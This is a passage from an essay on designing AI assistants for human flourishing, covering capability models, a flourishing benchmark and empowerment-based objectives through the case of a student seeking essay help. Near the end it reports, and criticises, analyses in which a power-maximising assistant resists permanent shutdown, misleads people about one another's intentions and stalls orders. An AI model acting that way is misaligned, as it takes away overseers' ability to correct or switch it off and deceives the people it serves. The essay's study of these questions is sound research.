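Without the assistant's guidance she has two options and neither meets both minimums, so Q* is empty. With guidance, Q* has one member. An average would not reveal this, since it gives the finished essay and guidance the same score. (Whether a single learned reward can express a threshold is a separate question.)

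London and Heidari's first condition is that an interaction must not empty Q*. A developer who withdrew guidance from this student would violate this condition, but an assistant that wrote her essay on request would not, provided she could have had guidance instead. They accept that people may choose to live below a threshold, such as someone who gives up her time off because she loves her job, but they object to her having no alternative.

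The model uses a valuation, v, to show how well a life is going by the person's own standards, which Q* does not show. The valuation scores each combination of functionings separately on each of her considered goals. For example, a student with free evenings might have two such goals, a good degree and a career in journalism. Finished essays score (8, 2) on these goals, guidance scores (6, 7), and copying a friend's old essay scores (5, 1). Copying is worse than finished essays on both goals. Finished essays and guidance cannot be ranked, because each is better on one goal and London and Heidari decline to add the scores. Some people hold that their goals have no common scale.

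Finished essays and guidance are therefore both "maximal" for her, meaning that she has no option that is better overall. The second condition is that, after an interaction, for each maximal option, she must still have one that is at least as good on every goal. An assistant that refused to write essays would fail this condition because it would take away (8, 2), and (6, 7) scores lower on the degree. An assistant that only wrote finished essays would also fail because it would take away (6, 7).

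This result depends on whether she really values the finished essay. London and Heidari distinguish v, which reflects a well-informed and considered life plan, from u, which covers any other preferences she may act on, such as a strong desire of the moment. If her request on Sunday night comes only from u, and on reflection she cares only about journalism, then guidance beats the finished essay outright and the second condition no longer protects her access to finished essays. But v is very close to an informed preference, and only r and θ are independent of what she wants, so the dispute over who decides what counts as informed arises here too.

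The same distinction separates trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker that plays music gives its owner a new option, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit has to improve her basic capabilities or advance her life plan. Once she is above all the thresholds, London and Heidari generally judge further help by her life plan alone. A student who already writes adequately therefore has no further claim to guidance under r and θ, though she may still want it.

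The model describes a person at the time of one interaction and treats her characteristics as fixed. London and Heidari recognise that practice changes them, as when an adult learns to read a second language, but they leave out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a whole life. This omission is serious when the capability is writing. Giving her one finished essay hardly affects her skill and meets both conditions. After forty, she may be unable to write an essay unaided, although none of the forty did noticeably more harm than the others.

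### When overriding someone is justified

London and Heidari's test for paternalism comes from a case on a subway platform. A man who means to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. They think the friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose on his own considered values, the man is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being dragged off harms him less than taking the wrong train would. If any of these conditions is not met, the paternalism is unjustified.

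If the assistant ignored the student's request and gave her guidance on the grounds that she had forgotten about next year's exam, it would fail the third requirement, because it could remind her instead. With the nursing student it would also fail the second, since she already knows what she would gain by writing. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, and they warn against reading their argument as support for paternalistic AI, partly because estimates of other people's values are often wrong. They are more sympathetic to restrictions that people set for themselves, such as software that stops someone from sending emails when drunk. A student could likewise tell the assistant on Sunday morning to refuse if she asks for a finished essay that night.

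The model thus gives merit goods a limited role. It can support the nursing student's claim to an opportunity to learn to write, but it can't justify requiring her to take it. Musgrave's community values would justify that requirement.

London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not for anyone to implement. They foresee significant ethical and technical difficulties in coding it into a system that automatically checks its own compliance. A developer who tried to implement it would need r, θ and v for every user, and a student's requests contain little evidence about any of them.

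### A benchmark for flourishing

Developers can already use a simpler tool, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. It tests language models with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality.

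About seven in ten of the questions have a correct answer, and many come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice. Other language models, each playing an expert in one dimension, judge the advice by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the person could act on it. They also judge it on any other dimension it touches, so advice on retirement savings can earn a score for relationships if it mentions talking to the family.

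Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of correct answers, the score for advice on that dimension, and the score for advice on other topics that touches it. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall result of the 28 models in the first round of tests. On faith its three numbers were 74, 43 and 25, which gives

(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 43.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on all seven dimensions, and o3 scored 72. No model reached Hilliard and colleagues' target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They chose the geometric mean because a very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A low score still hurts a model much less than it would under a threshold, since o3 came first despite scoring 43 on one dimension.

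The sponsors had a large influence on the faith dimension. Gloo, which supplies technology to churches and other religious organisations, directed the research. The other six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, director of the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its principal components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith after the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with a grounding in faith and an active church tend to flourish more in other parts of life. That finding fits VanderWeele's position at least as well as theirs, because it shows that faith is associated with flourishing, not that it is part of flourishing. Including faith noticeably changes the results, since o3's overall score would be about 78 without it.

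The scores for advice are also open to doubt. Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 88 for its health advice, against 92 for o3, and it beat o3 on happiness by 58 to 56. On the health questions with correct answers, it got 23% right and o3 got 78%. It seems more likely that the judges reward answers that sound like good advice than that a very weak model gives health advice nearly as good as a leading model's.

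The benchmark has no dimension for learning to write. The closest is character, which VanderWeele describes partly as being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A reply that does not answer the question gets the minimum score, which could count against an assistant that responded to the student's request with questions about her argument. The judges see only the reply, so the benchmark does not measure what anyone can do a term later.

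### Developers' written principles

A developer's written principles can shape a model during training, whereas a benchmark tests the finished model. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic discusses a case very like the student's, in which someone asks for a piece of code. She may not want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude is acceptable if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. It is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. Endorsement on reflection is an informed preference, so on this point Anthropic is closer to Harsanyi than to Musgrave.

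OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The first version, of May 2024, gives the example of a developer who instructs a maths tutor to give hints instead of answers. When a pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI's preferred reply is another hint, because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. A school can therefore treat learning as a merit good when it sets up a tutor, but the pupil can still get the full solution from a general assistant. In later versions, OpenAI added that the model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own.

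*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use such texts in training. In constitutional AI, the model uses the principles both to revise its own answers and to compare pairs of answers. Developers also use behavioural specifications to shape training, guide deployment and organise audits.

A principle can have the same effect as a bonus without anyone writing down a number. Suppose half the comparisons come from students, 30% of whom prefer guidance, and half from an AI judge that follows a principle about learning and prefers guidance 90% of the time. Guidance then wins 60% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the alternative. With the students' comparisons alone, it would score 0.85 lower, so the principle acts like a bonus of about 1.25. Rewording the principle, or changing the share of comparisons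 the AI judge makes, would change that figure.

None of this involves an explicit capability model. A constitution can mention a user's abilities, but it does not represent the set of things she could do or check that set against thresholds. In 2023 London and Heidari found that the capability approach had had little influence on AI ethics, and that earlier work mostly lacked a formal model. Laukkonen and colleagues sort existing attempts to go beyond harm avoidance into ten groups, from human feedback to "contemplative" training, none of which involves training a system on a model of users' capability sets. Researchers have trained agents to increase a person's empowerment, a related quantity that measures how much she can influence but not which of her options are valuable.

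### Flourishing as a target

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want flourishing to become a technical target in its own right. They argue that most alignment research aims to prevent harm, and that a model can satisfy every safety rule and still be of little benefit to its users. They think training on preferences does not solve this problem, because people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. They compare alignment research today to psychology before it studied wellbeing as well as illness.

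Their proposals cover every stage of development. They suggest that developers begin by writing evaluations that define the goal, and cite Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark as an early example. Developers would then select training data for what it contributes as well as for what it leaves out, and generate kinds of conversation that are rare on the internet. Their filters would have to distinguish moral depth from mere politeness. In the student's case, this might mean training on many conversations in which a good tutor helps somebody find her own argument.

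Laukkonen and colleagues are wary of paternalism and insist that flourishing must be "user-authored", so people and communities would decide what the system pursues on their behalf. Some might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development. A student could then authorise the assistant to hold her to her aim of writing well, much as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision.

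This answers the charge of imposition, but it gives up much of what made schooling a merit good for Musgrave. A student who most needs to learn to write may well choose the system that writes essays for her, as the nursing student certainly would. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the idea that a system should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate, so they presumably want a standard beyond her choice. They suggest that base models should reflect universal values "where possible", and that communities should adapt them. It remains unclear how far a university could then bind a student who disagrees.

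*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) gives less weight to preferences. Ruan, who works at VanderWeele's programme at Harvard, considers an economy in which AI does much of the cognitive work. Prices and wages would then be poor guides to what benefits people. Choices would be poor guides too, because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Ruan defines the value of something as its contribution to people's durable capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Value also depends on how the gains are distributed, and at critical thresholds a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another.

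By this standard, a finished essay has little value for a student who could have written a similar one herself, apart from the time it saves her. It may have no value for a student who can't write if she still can't write next year. Guidance could be very valuable to her, but less so if she would have learned just as much without it, from a seminar.

Ruan has deliberately left the theory without equations. Before anyone formalises it, Ruan wants them to state who benefits, which dimensions count, what the baseline is, how far ahead to look, where the thresholds are and who has the authority to decide. That order is sensible, but it leaves developers with nothing yet to put into a reward.

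### Who draws up the list

All these proposals need a list of goods, or at least a way to arrive at one. London and Heidari refer to Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, which she set out in full in 2000. Three concern the body: a life of normal length, good health, and safety from violence. The other seven are the use of one's mind and senses, emotional attachment, practical reason (planning one's own life), affiliation with other people, contact with nature, play, and some control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum includes an adequate education, with literacy and basic mathematics and science, under the use of mind and senses. Her list therefore covers the student's writing, while the Flourishing AI Benchmark and ICECAP-A have no heading for knowledge.

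Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice has to commit to a list of capabilities. Some freedoms are trivial and others are harmful, such as the freedom to pollute, so it isn't enough to say that people should have more freedom. Someone who is denied schooling also needs a definite entitlement she can hold her government to. Nussbaum describes the list as open to revision and keeps it general so that each country can work out the details.

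In 2004 Sen objected to a single fixed list of capabilities that theorists choose without public discussion, though he accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty. He argued that the right list depends on its purpose and on the society that uses it, and that discussion can change people's minds about what belongs on it. He also thought a fixed list would leave less for democracy to decide.

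Nussbaum's argument has some force for AI, because a developer has to train the model on something before any public debate is over. But Sen's objection is stronger here than it was against Nussbaum. She was proposing principles for constitutions that citizens would adopt and amend, whereas a company can adopt a list on its own and apply it to users in many countries. Faith, for example, became a seventh of a flourishing score without the kind of public discussion Sen had in mind.

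Developers have tried something closer to his approach. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The participants voted online without deliberating together, so the exercise was more like a poll than public reasoning. Even a list of goods that everyone accepted would not settle how much of each good is enough. For example, people who agree that everyone should be able to write may disagree about whether that means being able to write a letter to the council or a 3,000-word essay.

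Critics also complain that capabilities are hard to verify, since they include options that people never take up. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that opportunity is impossible to measure, and London and Heidari cite him when they decline to treat Q itself as a measure of freedom. When the two students hand in the same AI-written essay, for example, nothing in it shows which of them could have written it.

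A developer could test writing by examining both students without the assistant. It could also run a trial, giving one group of students finished essays for a term and another group guidance, and then examining them all. Practical reason and affiliation are harder to examine, so the developer might have to rely on what people report about themselves, as ICECAP-A does. Even for writing, the trial would give only group averages at the end of term, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. The developer would have to train a model to predict from a conversation how well the student will later be able to write without the assistant.

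## The view that AI should protect what people are able to do

Some researchers think that a developer can protect the student's ability to write without drawing up a list of goods. They want an assistant to preserve or widen what a person can do and let her decide how to use it. The assistant would have to work out which futures would be open to the student if it gave her a finished essay, and which if it spent the evening guiding her, but it would not have to work out whether she hopes to be a journalist. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare this to good parenting, which equips a child to make her own decisions instead of settling on the best outcome for her in advance.

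Under the proposal, the assistant also doesn't have to infer people's goals, which it can easily get wrong. A person's options depend more on how the world works, which an assistant can learn by observing which events lead to which others. But it is hard to measure those options in a way that reflects what matters to the person.

### Empowerment

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* in 2005. They wanted one quantity that any animal or robot would benefit from increasing, whatever its particular needs. A bacterium benefits from more sugar, a chimpanzee from higher social status and a person from more money, because each gives them more choice about what to do next. Players of the board game Othello also tend to do better when they have more moves available.

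Counting actions is not enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated acting as a way of sending a message. In information theory, a channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the most information, in bits, that the received signal can contain about the sent one. Here the sent signal is a person's sequence of actions, A, and the received signal is the state she later observes, S′. Her empowerment in state s is

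E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing her actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over every possible mix of actions, so the measure concerns how she could affect the world, not what she actually does (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

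In a world without chance, her actions completely determine the later state, so H(S′ | A, s) is 0. H(S′ | s) is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, when it equals log₂ N. Without chance, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states, a simplification that *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relies on. Four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3. If everything she does leads to the same state, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Chance lowers the figure. Two reliable buttons with different results give 1 bit, but only about 0.53 bits if each button produces the other's result one time in ten.

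Suppose the student's assistant will write an essay on any of four set titles. She has four possible essays, or 2 bits. If she can also decide whether the essay argues for or against, she has eight possible essays, or 3 bits. If she can choose between two fonts instead, she also has eight possible essays and 3 bits.

### Why counting options goes wrong

Economists had already run into this problem. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three conditions:

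- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that these conditions, though each sounds reasonable, together allow only one ranking, by the number of options. For example, an assistant that offers only an essay in Arial and one that offers only guidance provide equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. If both also offer an essay in Times, they must still provide equal freedom under the third condition, so a choice between two fonts counts for as much as a choice between an essay and guidance.

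Pattanaik and Xu call the counting rule "naive", and the example suggests that the third condition is at fault. Adding an essay in Times expands a menu that offers only guidance, but it adds almost nothing to a menu that offers the same essay in Arial. Anyone who drops the condition has to judge which options are alike, and then which differences are important. Sen made the second kind of judgement when he ranked freedom from malaria above another brand of washing powder. Kreps avoids the problem by valuing options according to what a person might want, which makes that person's preferences the standard again.

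Empowerment has the same weakness, as Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged. They imagined a creature that lives in complete darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment and eyes took resources to maintain, the creature would lose its eyes. But if it could produce a flash of light that its eyes detected, it would keep both its eyes and its ability to flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

They also noticed that the count depends on which differences an observer records. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result for an observer who looks only at the page. A developer could therefore deal with the fonts by describing the student's future only in terms of her marks and what she can write unaided. That works, but the developer then decides which differences matter, much as Nussbaum did when she drew up her list.

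### Assistants trained to increase empowerment

Early tests used very simple worlds. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *AvE* in which a person crosses a grid to a goal that the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant moves blocks out of her way. Computing empowerment took too long, so they instead simulated a person moving at random and measured how widely her final positions varied. They believed theirs was the first successful use of the idea with real people. The method could not outperform an assistant that knew the goal, but they saw it as useful where the goal is hard to infer.

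To get a method that would work in larger worlds, Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, and called the result *effective empowerment*. Their system learns two predictors of the future, one that uses the person's current action and one that does not. The assistant's reward is how much better the first predictor does, which measures how much her action matters. They also proved that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person achieves. The proof assumes that every state of the world is equally likely to matter to her, so a student would be as likely to care about the font as about the argument.

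They tested the method with computer programs standing in for people, on grids with two to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a cooking game. On the simplest grid it matched AvE, though it learned more slowly, and on the harder ones it did much better. In Overcooked's cramped kitchen it scored 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward and 5 for AvE. However, an assistant that acted at random scored 69 there, so much of its lead came from how badly the other two did. Across three kitchens, it scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant.

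Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it can leave out options a person doesn't use. The mutual information between an action and the future cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action. If the student always asks for a finished essay, her request is certain, so her effective empowerment at that moment is 0, however many other requests she could have made. By this measure, a person who always fasts would gain nothing from having food available.

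Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a person types. They reasoned that people have little influence over the future while typing predictable text, so an assistant should complete that text and stop where the person has a decision to make.

To find those places, they cut an existing program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of one) after the cut. They then train the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose token probabilities, multiplied together, stay above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.4 for the next four tokens, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.35. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the person.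 The method, called Empower, needs no ratings from anyone.

Predictable text can't have much influence, for the same reason that a habitual request can't, but unpredictable text may not have much either. For example, a programmer's name for a variable can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. Empower would leave the name to her just as it would leave her a real design decision, so it has some of the same problem as with fonts.

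Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with a language model acting as the programmer. Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with a baseline that learned from the same programs without the rule about predictability. They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on Python problems for 15 minutes with an assistant trained with Empower and 15 minutes with the same underlying model without that training, which could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

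Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the baseline. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the baseline, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the baseline's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

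This is decent evidence that people like a coding assistant that stops at the right point. It is weaker evidence that the assistant empowers them, since the main outcomes were what people preferred and accepted, not what they could do afterwards. Ellis and colleagues also based the user study's threshold on preferences, choosing a value of only about 0.06 because people in a pilot liked it. At that threshold, the assistant could complete ten tokens in a row while assigning each a probability of only 76%.

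Ellis and colleagues think the approach would suit writing too. Such an assistant would finish the student's stock phrases and stop when she reached a new claim, leaving the argument to her. That would work for an experienced writer, but a beginner may still need practice at the predictable parts, such as introducing a quotation or linking two paragraphs.

### Measuring the power to attain goals

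Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they are trying to get. Suppose somebody changes the essay assistant so that each of the four titles produces an essay on one of the other three. Different requests lead to different essays, so the student still has 2 bits of empowerment, but she never gets the essay she asks for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person who can reliably attain many distinct goals has at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that a person with a great deal of empowerment may be unable to attain any of her goals. It also proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer to give people control over things irrelevant to every goal they might have.

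Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, had already developed an alternative with Ram Potham, an independent researcher. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measures roughly how many goals a person can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which they published in August 2026, rebuilds the measure from explicit axioms. The assistant has a model of how people behave when they pursue various goals, but it forms no belief about which goal anyone has.

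A goal, g, is a set of states in which it counts as attained. C(g) is the probability that a person would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham call this her capability to attain g. Her individual power combines the figures for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where ζ > 1.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as under empowerment. The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably attain. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, each probability is squared. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes each attainable with probability 1/2, is worth log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

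Here is how the measure might apply to the student, with invented probabilities for three goals.

| If she pursued this goal | Finished essays only | Guidance only | Both on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good mark this term | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Writing unaided next year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Defending an essay in person | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Individual power, in bits | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Offering both is best, because she can pursue each goal in the way that suits it. The assistant reaches this result without asking what she wants.

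The figures for "both on offer" assume that a student who wanted to learn would choose guidance. But if the assistant's model of her predicts that she would often give in late at night and take the finished essay, her chances of achieving the second and third goals might fall to 0.5 each. Her power with both on offer would then be 0.39 bits, less than with guidance alone, and an assistant that maximised her power would stop offering finished essays. A measure that accounts for human weakness can therefore lead to paternalism even though it favours no particular goal.

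Human limits also affect how many options the assistant should offer. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option she is after as any other option. With k options, she picks the right one with probability 10/(9 + k). With ζ = 2, her power is greatest at nine options, because beyond that mistakes outweigh variety. An assistant that maximised empowerment instead would keep adding options. The peak at nine is a good reply to the complaint that assistants that maximise people's power would give them too many choices, but it doesn't ensure that the nine options are worth having.

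### How far this resembles Sen's capabilities

Heitzig and Potham say that the capability approach inspired their measure, and the two are similar. The formula estimates what a person would attain if she tried, so an option counts even if she never takes it up. Sen distinguished a person who is fasting from one who is starving for the same reason. The estimate also depends on her cognitive limits, her expectations of other people and social norms, which play much the same role as Sen's conversion factors.

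But all goals count alike, because one of the axioms, neutrality, requires individual power to depend only on how attainable the goals are and not on what they are. For Sen, it matters which options are valuable. Suppose the list of goals includes having an essay in each of 100 fonts. If a person can be sure of attaining all 100, they add 100 to the sum, while being able to write adds at most 1.

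The measure also favours strength in one area over adequacy in several. If a student has just two goals, getting a good mark and writing unaided, the squares of probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 0.90, while those of 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 0.72. By this measure, a student who will probably get the mark but probably can't write unaided has more power than one with a fair chance of both. Under London and Heidari's thresholds, by contrast, a high mark cannot make up for falling below the minimum in writing.

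Heitzig and Potham chose not to follow London and Heidari's model. They argue that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and that an AI system would need a deep understanding of what states of the world mean to people to apply one. Their own measure relies mostly on which states can follow from which, but somebody still has to supply the set of possible goals. They hope to derive it from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have, which would presumably leave out most of the fonts. The measure would then use information about what people in general want, though not about what this student wants. In their 2026 paper, they warn that a badly chosen set of goals could produce "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

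### People the assistant is not serving

An assistant could increase the student's options by booking every free appointment at the university's writing centre in case she needs one, but this would leave her classmates with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this *bystander disempowerment*. It occurs whenever a bystander has less empowerment under the trained assistant than she would under an assistant that acts at random.

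They prove a condition under which such a drop is certain. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but make the bystander lose at least δ bits each. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the random one does, added up over time, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If ηδ > ε, the bystander loses overall. For example, if 10 extra actions take away 0.2 bits each, she loses 2 bits, and gains of up to 1.5 bits cannot make up for that. The theorem does little more than compare losses with gains, and experiments are needed to find out how often the condition holds.

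Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on 5 × 5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
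|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The full range, 27% to 96%, should be read with care because any drop counts, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score around 50%. Most of the figures are near or below that, and only the 96% is far above it. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing her removes. The assistant that maximises empowerment models her as moving at random, so it gains less by stopping her. On this evidence, defenders of empowerment can fairly say that inferring the user's goal was at least as bad for bystanders as maximising empowerment, and much worse when the assistant was powerful.

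Empowering the user still harmed the bystander in some layouts. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave her there because the user never needed that corner.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts, where users and bystanders had to collect a key before they could enter their goals. Maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. However, it significantly reduced the user's reward. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which is hard with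 more than a few people.

Heitzig and Potham go further and build fairness into the objective. With Iₕ for the power of each person h, the power of the whole group at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ), where ξ > 0.

With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, while 5 bits for one and 1 bit for the other give only 0.91, although the total is 6 bits in both cases. A person's last bit gets particular protection. If two people have 1 bit each, no increase for one can make up for the other dropping to 0. An assistant that counted the student's classmates would therefore have good reason to leave them some appointments.

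The objective then combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

E is the average over possible futures, t is the number of steps from now, and γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. η sets how heavily periods of low power count, and ρ does the same for uncertain futures. This η is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' η. If η and ρ are both 1 and we ignore discounting, two periods at 2 bits give L = 1, while one at 3 bits and one at 1 bit give L = 0.68. The assistant favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always take the best-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power.

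Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in small mathematical examples, and some are uncomfortable. Such an assistant would usually let people pause it, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because the assistant would act this way only when doing so increased people's measured power. But the measure's designers expect it to be incomplete, so it seems a poor reason to let a system decide whether people may switch it off permanently.

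### Commitments and dependence

Many worthwhile choices close off options. A student who commits herself to nursing gives up other careers. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and will have far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that simply maximised the couple's empowerment might try to discourage them.

Heitzig and Potham reply that having a child is itself one of the goals a couple might pursue, and if the assistant always obstructed it, the couple's capability to attain it would be zero. The assistant should therefore check that they mean it and then help. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once and then obey. This is much better than obstruction, but in the example the assistant has committed in advance to obeying. Without such a commitment,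 it could find a reason to stall each time an order would close off other options.

Another objection is that counting every goal equally ignores good evidence about what someone wants. Heitzig and Potham accept that an assistant can use such evidence, and suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. The assistant could then give the fonts almost no weight. But, like Russell's assistant, it would stop protecting the student's ability to write if it became sure that she would never want to. Counting every goal equally protects abilities that she shows no interest in, along with many that nobody needs.

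Dependence on the assistant is a further difficulty. If the assistant is always available, a student can always hand in a good essay. Her capability to attain that goal is 1 whether or not she can write one herself, so teaching her doesn't raise it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may fail at some point. With a 5% chance of failure, her capability is 0.95 if she depends on the assistant entirely, and still 1 if she can always write the essay herself. This gives the assistant a reason to teach her, and the strength of that reason depends on the chance of failure its designers tell it to assume.

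## The view that AI should learn values and norms instead of choices

An assistant can protect the student's ability to write without knowing why she might want to write. Other researchers think an AI system should learn such reasons. They want it to learn the values behind people's choices and the norms that people accept for the different roles a system can play.

### What preferentism assumes

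Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, break the preferentism they reject into four theses:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rationality consists in maximising expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
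- An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Someone can hold one thesis without the others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two. A developer who fits a reward model to students' choices relies on the first, and a developer who pools the choices of many students also relies on the fourth.

The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it, which Harsanyi proved in 1955 and alignment researchers now apply to AI. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

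U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's premises. If a person cannot rank all her options, she has no utility function to add to the sum. The theorem also requires everyone to share the same beliefs, but a student and a teacher may disagree about the chance of an oral exam.

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out how the field understands values. Most of the papers did not define values and used "preferences" as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues based their reading partly on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, so they were looking for preferentism, but it is fairly easy to check whether a paper defines its central term. The result suggests that many researchers adopted preferences by default, though it doesn't show that preferences are a bad stand-in.

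### What preferences leave out

Philosophers call "good" and "better" thin concepts because they evaluate something without describing it. "Honest" and "cruel" are thick concepts because they also describe it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is thin, since it only ranks one option above another, while values such as health, beauty and humour are thick.

The difference matters when a system is used in a new situation. Suppose two students prefer guidance to a finished essay. One wants to understand the novel she is writing about, and the other wants to hand in her own work. The assistant offers an AI-written essay with a commentary explaining every step. The first student might be happy with that, but the second would not. If their past choices are identical, a reward model trained on those choices has no basis for treating them differently.

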